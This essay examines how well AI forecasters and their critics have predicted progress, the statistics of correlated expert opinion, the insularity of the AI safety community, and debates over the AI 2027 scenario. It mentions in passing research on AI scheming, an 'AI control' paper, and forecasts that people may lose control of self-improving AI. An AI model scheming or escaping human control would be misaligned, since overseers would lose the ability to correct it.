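Geoffrey Hinton, who did some of the most important work on neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Marcus points out that the number of radiologists has kept growing. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The distinction is fair, but his advice was about training people, and a hospital that took it would now be short of radiologists. Hinton had experience building the technology but not working as a radiologist, and a radiologist could have told him that much of the job isn't reading images.

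Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, is the best example for Hotz's side. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every New Year's Day since. Many were much more cautious than companies' claims at the time. For example, he thought dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. His caution about self-driving cars has held up far better than the predictions that they would soon be everywhere.

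Brooks deserves credit for publicly tracking how his predictions turn out. But many of them, unlike the one about robot hands, give only an earliest year, so they can be wrong only if the event happens sooner. "Not before 2030" is equally correct if the event happens in 2031 or in 2100. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him or compare him properly with the AI Futures authors. His record is good evidence that a roboticist can recognise premature claims about robots, but weaker evidence about when the robots will come.

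Marcus, a scientist rather than an engineer, made several checkable claims in his 2025 review of AI 2027. He saw only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of that year. This looks right, since the forecasters later found AI's contribution to research behind their schedule. But he also thought it far more likely that developers would spend years debugging demonstrations of such agents. Within about 19 months, Hotz was using one model to direct several others on a working server. When Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". According to Todd, Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw that progress.

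Marcus's main prediction is still open. He wrote that AI 2027 almost certainly underestimates the time until general intelligence, by years if not decades. He highly doubted that AGI would arrive within three years but wouldn't rule it out within ten. Like Brooks, he has predicted delays better than he has predicted what software would achieve. He also counts other people's failures more often than he gives probabilities of his own. In one post, he reports that documented court cases involving lawyers and AI hallucinations rose from 112 to 914 in under a year. The problem is continuing, but lawyers' use of AI has also grown, so the models' error rate could have gone up or down.

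Hotz has a record on self-driving cars too. In September 2016, he announced that comma.ai would ship a $999 device, the comma one, by the end of the year. He cancelled it in October, after the American road-safety regulator wrote to ask him for evidence that it was safe. His company later sold other devices, so the engineering was achievable. He missed his date because of the regulator, the kind of obstacle he now accuses others of overlooking.

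His more recent views, summarised from an interview in TBPN Digest's *George Hotz* (2025), mix first-hand knowledge with guesswork. He estimated that comma.ai was about two years behind Tesla, a gap he was well placed to judge and had no commercial reason to exaggerate. He also claimed that Waymo, Google's sister company, employs more than 1.2 remote operators for each of its robotaxis. His main evidence was that nobody had seen a photograph of the operations centre. Companies have many reasons not to publish photographs of an office, and he could not learn how many people Waymo employs from building a driver-assistance device.

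### Hotz in November 2026

Hotz has withdrawn his most important forecast, which was that progress from current AI methods would level off. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, posted on 30 November 2026, he recalls that he expected this a few model generations earlier because he thought mediocre training data would produce mediocre models. "In retrospect, that was dumb," he writes.

He changed his mind after seeing what new models could do in his own field. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 passed every hidden test on a university programming assignment, with code a third as long as the rival models' code. Google's Gemini Neon wrote better GPU kernels (the small programs that run calculations on a graphics chip) than he could. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 directed other models to build a server that outperformed any he could produce, no matter how much time he had.

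So his experience let him recognise better code when he saw it, but not predict that it was coming. Some people with less experience of chips and compilers had predicted it, and the forecasters he had mocked in July were more accurate about software than he was.

He now takes AI safety more seriously and is more frightened of AI that improves itself and of a single AI or group taking control. He still thinks it unlikely that anybody will gain such a decisive advantage that they think they can wipe everyone else out, though he says the chance isn't zero. He would support a pause if someone could arrange it by magic, but he fears that a real one would centralise power, which was also his objection to AI 2040.

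None of his examples involves a factory, a shipment or a mechanical part. He doesn't retract his points that chips take three months to make and freight takes three weeks by sea, and better GPU code isn't evidence against either. He also doesn't explain why he thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely. The reason could be physical limits, or that rival companies would have similar AI.

However, one remark weakens his earlier case. He thinks much of today's software is so inefficient that far better software could achieve a great deal on existing hardware. If programs now get a tenth of the useful work a chip could do, and AI rewrote them to get half, the chips already in datacentres would do five times as much without any new plants or shipping. That could make up for a long wait for new chips in an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't supply the steel or gears for a robot economy.

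His views on robots support the same conclusion. In the 2025 interview, he said that factories need pairs of arms fixed to tables, not humanoids, and that the arms on sale were already good enough mechanically. The only difficulty, he said, was software, mainly because machines need a thousand times as much data as people to learn a task. If he was right, better AI would remove the chief obstacle to automating many factory jobs, though manufacturers would still have to make and install the arms. His November post gives him more reason to expect better AI.

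### Matching the experience to the question

People with practical experience are most useful for finding what a plan leaves out. A radiologist knows which parts of the job happen away from the screen, and a production engineer knows to ask what happens when the only supplier of a gear sends the wrong one. A forecaster who lacks this knowledge can ask people who have it.

Practical experience is less help in estimating how long the omitted step will take. METR's programmers misjudged tasks they had just finished, and the climate experts expected 60 times as much carbon capture as there turned out to be. Records of many similar projects give better estimates than the memory of someone who worked on a few, though an engineer's experience helps in deciding which projects are similar.

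People who follow AI closely and take recent trends seriously have predicted the next year or two of AI software better than most superforecasters and many AI researchers. Experience with hardware has given no visible advantage in those predictions. It should matter more when forecasting robot production, but nobody has scored engineers and AI forecasters on the same questions about that.

AI 2027 guesses that superintelligence would make factory conversion five times as fast. Checking that guess requires both practical experience and project records. People who have converted factories could list the steps and say which ones have to wait for others, and the records could supply the time each step has taken. If the steps that no planner can shorten take up more than a fifth of the total time, a fivefold speed-up is impossible.

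## How insular the forecasting community is

Critics who call the AI forecasters a cult are accusing them of insularity, which means sharing sources, contacts and assumptions and having little to do with informed outsiders. A forecaster who has never converted a factory can ask somebody who has, but these critics doubt that the forecasters ask.

Several kinds of record give clues about insularity, though no single number measures it. Author lists show who writes papers with whom, grants and staff biographies show something about who pays and employs whom, and acknowledgements name some of the people who read drafts. The most useful evidence is whether outside criticism has ever changed a forecast, because a close-knit group that corrects its mistakes is less worrying than a loose one that ignores them.

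### What a hundred opinions are worth

People who read the same things and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of asking several experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated this reduction in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

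In the simplest case, n experts are equally good, and the error in each one's estimate has a variance (average squared size) of σ². The errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one expert's mistake says nothing about another's, and if ρ is 1, they all make the same mistake. The error in the average of their estimates then has a variance of

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For independent experts this is just σ²/n, so n correlated experts are worth

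n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Experts asked | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The value cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many experts are added. The title of a later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), sums up the problem well.

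Suppose a project has 100 reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5. Their combined judgment is as accurate as that of 1.98 independent experts. Adding 900 more people like them raises that figure to just under 2. If the project gives each opinion the right weight, adding one equally good outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs raises it to 2.98. Even if the outsider's errors are typically twice as large, it rises to 2.23.

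Reviewers also catch mistakes, which takes only one person who knows the answer. If each of 100 reviewers independently has a 3 percent chance of noticing that a schedule leaves no time to make a gear, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will. But if none of them has ever ordered a gear, the chance that anyone notices may be close to zero.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI forecasters. The AI Digest survey gives slight evidence of shared error, since three members of the AI Futures Project all expected too much progress on software benchmarks. But the experts, superforecasters and members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel all underestimated AI. Most of them don't share an office or a circle of friends, but people who don't know each other can make the same mistake if they start from the same public information.

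### The people who read AI 2027

AI 2027's front page mentions feedback from over 100 people. The AI Futures Project reports on its About page that hundreds of people reviewed the text, and it names 79 who agreed to be acknowledged. By the formula, those 79 are equivalent to about nine independent reviewers if their errors correlate at 0.1, and about two if they correlate at 0.5. Doubling the list would hardly change either figure, so who the reviewers were matters more than how many there were.

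Many of the people on the list are well known in AI safety. They include Ryan Greenblatt, who later signed AI 2040, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Larsen's former employer. Adam Binksmith runs AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded. William MacAskill helped start effective altruism, and Holden Karnofsky co-founded the funder Coefficient Giving.

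The list also includes people from outside that circle, such as Gary Marcus and Anton Korinek, an academic economist who studies AI. None of the well-known people on it comes from manufacturing, but dozens of the others are not public figures, and one of them may well have run a plant.

According to a reply under a later critique of AI 2027, the project had sent Marcus the whole draft, including the background research, not only the small part he says he read. If so, the project gave one of its sharpest critics more opportunity to object than he used.

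The project also invited people to play out the scenario. By the time it wrote its About page, it had run more than 30 versions of a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise brought in people who know how a government or an AI company might react, but was less likely to include anyone who knows how long an industrial press or furnace takes to arrive.

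The project commissioned what it calls independent forecasting of timelines, takeoff and revenue from a company named FutureSearch. It thanks four people for those forecasts, and one of them, Tolga Bilge, is also a listed reviewer. Another listed reviewer, Nikola Jurkovic, co-wrote the timelines forecast. Someone can do both jobs honestly, but Bilge and Jurkovic should each be counted only once among the project's contributors and reviewers.

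Agreement between separate scenarios needs similar care. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, held structured sessions with an independent group of experts for its own AI scenarios, but it also gathered informal feedback from existing projects, including AI 2027. Any resemblance between its scenarios and AI 2027 may be partly due to that feedback.

### Money, jobs and friendships

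Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the fullest journalistic account of these connections, reports that donors with ties to effective altruism dominate AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI".

METR, whose measurements of coding tasks underlie many of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, is a good example. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from Todd's charity, 80,000 Hours. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

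The article adds that in the San Francisco Bay Area, it would be hard to find a safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at an AI company. An independent researcher who was hiring for a new team told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is attractive because he doesn't have to vet a stranger.

The AI Futures Project has somewhat different main backers but other ties to the same community. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, designed and built the AI 2027 website. Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer when AI 2027 appeared, also helped manage an AI venture fund and charitable foundation. The project's About page directs people who want to get involved to training programmes such as MATS, which depends largely on effective altruist donors.

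This doesn't prove that the forecasters share errors. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which still published a long article on the dangers of insularity. Epoch AI, another grantee, published the essay arguing that almost nobody works out how hard a future technology would be to build. A shared funder is a problem when the people it funds avoid conclusions it would dislike, and neither Transformer nor Epoch AI did that.

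People inside the field also call it insular. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts a standard list of questions, including what the movement had got wrong. Their answers included insularity, a lack of independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical arguments. The interviewer may have picked unusually self-critical people, and some important organisations took no part.

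### What studies of the community have found

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied AI forecasting as one of four activities in a wider community, along with web forums and career advice, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that together these activities sustain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

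They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI risk, and chooses a career that fits what the forums recommend. At an AI company, the student helps build language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. At each stage, the student hears from people who already agree about what matters.

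The student is fictional. The study describes the community but doesn't measure how often its members consult outsiders. It also excludes other communities by design, so it can't show that AI safety is more insular than economics or climate science.

The study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* that had a critical aim of its own. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's introduction, which argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science papers can say. Both writers of that introduction had ties to the research institute Data & Society. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which has a co-author from the same institute, also describes AI safety as insular, but takes much of its description from Ahmed and colleagues. The formula for correlated experts applies to critics too, so the study and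 *Whose Safety?* together are much weaker evidence of insularity than two independent findings would be.

When somebody posted the study's introduction on LessWrong, it drew three comments, none of which discussed the argument. Two complained that the text was hard to read, and in the third, the poster explained that somebody else had written the paper. One thread is very little evidence, but Ahmed and colleagues would expect this kind of reaction.

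### Counting co-authors

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how often researchers in AI safety, who worry about loss of control and catastrophe, write papers with researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 11,831 by searching for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed an author as pure safety if all the matching terms in the author's papers came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. For the main analysis they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

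Their headline result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one camp. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5 percent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 percent. It seems odd that the total is higher than both of its parts, but the arithmetic explains it. For every collaboration between the camps, 73.5 percent implies 2.77 within safety, and 68.2 percent implies 2.14 within ethics. The share within a camp is then

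(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1 percent.

The three figures are exactly consistent if the calculation excludes every collaboration involving a mixed author. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 percent, were mixed, so the result describes only the half of the researchers who stick to one subject. It doesn't measure how often mixed authors work with either group.

Authors who stick to one subject do collaborate within their own camp more often than chance would predict. The two groups are of similar size, so random pairing would put about 51 percent of their collaborations within one camp. Some of the other results are weaker, including the finding that links between the camps depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels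 at random, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network.

They also measured what share of author pairs could be connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships. The share was 23.6 percent within safety, 16.9 percent between safety and ethics, and 15 percent within ethics. By this measure, an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

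Most specialists, including cardiologists, write papers mainly with other people in their specialism, and people don't normally treat this as evidence of a cult. Roytburg and Miller showed that the clustering in their network isn't an accident by comparing the network with randomly altered versions of itself. To find out whether the clustering is unusually strong, somebody would have to run the same calculation on other neighbouring subjects, such as labour economics and macroeconomics.

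The two camps' concerns also overlap considerably, although that doesn't mean they work together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed 3,555 papers and found that both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

Safety researchers are a poor substitute for AI forecasters. The study covers only conference papers, so it leaves out AI 2027, which was published as a website. Of the people who signed the two scenarios, Greenblatt is among the most likely to appear in the data, because he led a well-known paper on "AI control", which is one of the search terms. A forecaster who has never written a paper with an ethics researcher might still talk to manufacturers every week. The study suggests that the wider community clusters, but it doesn't show whether the forecasters talk to people who make things.

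### The dispute over peer review

Journals and conferences traditionally ask other specialists to review a paper before they publish it. AI 2027 didn't go through this process, and neither did most of the forecasts in this dispute. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known complaint about this. He had asked for a mathematical model of how AI was supposed to end the world, like the models for climate change and epidemics, and nobody could show him one. He thought people who were so worried should build such models and submit them to journals.

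The researchers' main answer is that journals are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Kokotajlo estimates that AI's boost to programmers' speed doubles every five months, so it would grow by about half in three months.

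That is a good reason to publish a forecast of coding ability quickly, but it doesn't apply to the physical part of AI 2027. The weight of a car factory and the time it takes to build one change very little in three months. Industrial engineers could have spent a year reviewing the appendix on the robot economy without it going out of date.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, heard other, less flattering reasons when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues. Some told him that they didn't know how to write papers for them, or were too busy. A more insular answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

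The separation also harms the research. Academics who study language complain that newcomers from AI safety "reinvent" existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming by AI with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did. They warned that a small, overlapping set of authors, all expecting AGI soon, had written most of the claims about scheming.

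The charge that safety researchers avoid peer review is becoming out of date, however. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 percent in 2025 (about 1,300). *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed research, warns that it misses much of the field because it excludes preprints and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion happens. Most forecasting work appears in these excluded sources.

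Peer review isn't the same as an independent check, either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and only one person classified the papers. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations.

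For AI 2027, the choice of reviewers would matter more than the name of the journal. Two reviewers from a machine-learning conference might catch an error in a model of coding ability, but they would probably know no more about high-precision gears than the authors do.

The other reply to Cowen is that forecasters publish their work openly, where anyone can criticise it. AI 2027 came with five research supplements and the code for its simulations. Critics could at least inspect its model, although the model estimated when AI would reach certain abilities, not how the world would end. Someone had examined it in great detail within three months of publication.

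### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, the computational physicist who examined the falling apple, published a critique of the timelines supplement that was almost as long as the supplement itself. The supplement estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its methods took the trend in METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and extended it to a threshold.

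The two main forecasters disagreed widely about that threshold. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to complete tasks that take a person ten years, while Jurkovic chose six weeks. A gap that large suggests they weren't simply repeating a shared opinion. But both applied their thresholds to the same curves, and titotal objected mainly to those curves.

Each forecaster gave about 40 percent of the weight to a steady exponential trend and about 40 percent to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The difference is enormous. Suppose AI can now complete 15-minute tasks and the next doubling takes six months. If every doubling takes six months, there are ten in five years, and the length reaches 256 hours, or a little over six working weeks. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the total time for all future doublings,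 however many there are, is

6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

In this version the length of task becomes infinite after the same five years.

titotal drew two accelerating curves that both fitted METR's past measurements closely. One reached infinity by 2030 and the other reached only a few months. The data could not decide between them, so the forecast depended on which curve the forecasters had found plausible beforehand. titotal also found that the simulations gave the starting length as exactly 15 minutes, with no allowance for error, and that the written description misrepresented parts of the code.

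Lifland read the critique before publication to look for factual errors. He agreed with some of it and promised several changes to the supplement. An updated model, released the same month, addressed some of the objections, though titotal thought most still applied. In December 2025 the team published a new model.

The December model kept the disputed assumption in a different form. When a reader made every doubling equally hard, the model's date for an Automated Coder moved to 2042. Kokotajlo's median a month later was late 2029. So the forecasters changed their documents and code in response to criticism, but kept the belief that did most to bring the date forward. The team's dates moved later during 2025, though nobody outside the team can say how much titotal contributed.

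titotal is only partly an outsider. A physicist who claims no expertise in AI has a different training from the forecasters, but titotal posts on the same forums, and readers there praised the critique warmly. One wrote that anybody who doubted a rapid intelligence explosion before seeing the model would still doubt it afterwards, which seems a fair description of both sides.

### Other exchanges with opponents

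The forecasters have also looked for opponents by inviting sceptics to bet. A few weeks after AI 2027 appeared, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* reported that many had accepted. Both people in a bet have to write down what would prove them wrong, but neither has to study the other's reasons.

Forecasters had a more substantial exchange with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay, came out in the same month as AI 2027 and argued that AI would spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025 they and several AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it became far more capable than it was then, and that a strong form of AGI would not be normal and might not arrive this decade. They also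 agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

The statement listed views the two sides could share and left their disagreement about timing in place. Narayanan and Kapoor are real outsiders to the forecasters' social circle, and their emphasis on slow adoption is much closer to the critics' complaint of detachment from the real world than anything in titotal's critique. They also have a circle of their own. Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and a notice from the center describes Shazeda Ahmed's work with several colleagues there on the culture of AI safety.

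The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most careful test of what happens when opponents talk. In a study published in 2024, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

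Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20. In a related study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 such questions, so there are plenty of questions but too few that people on both sides consider decisive.

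Most of these sceptics came from outside the AI safety world, so the result counts against the charge of insularity. If the concerned group held its views only because it had never heard the objections, the discussions should have changed those views more than they did, which means isolation can't be the whole explanation. Both groups may also have been stubborn, or too settled in their assumptions for a few weeks of argument to matter.

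Patel had planned a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil for his podcast, but in the episode, published on 27 November 2026, they agreed about a lot. Both thought the world needed a serious plan for superintelligence and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty might be necessary.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differed most on whether AI could improve itself very rapidly with a roughly fixed stock of computing power and data. Erdil put the chance of this over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. When Patel suggested that Kokotajlo expected everyone to be dead within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him and said that people would probably lose control of AI unless the companies slowed down a great deal.

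The outcome will only partly settle their disagreement. Suppose Erdil gives the explosion a 20 percent chance of happening within the three years, Kokotajlo gives it 50 percent, and a listener starts out trusting them equally. The listener should then favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1 if it happens, and Erdil by only 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't.

According to Patel, neither man changed his probability. Erdil also comes from the same professional world. He works at Google DeepMind, used to work at Epoch AI and, like Kokotajlo, had appeared on the podcast before. He is a good opponent on how fast software can improve, but a production engineer would be a better opponent on how fast a factory can improve, and none of the opponents in these exchanges was known for running a factory.
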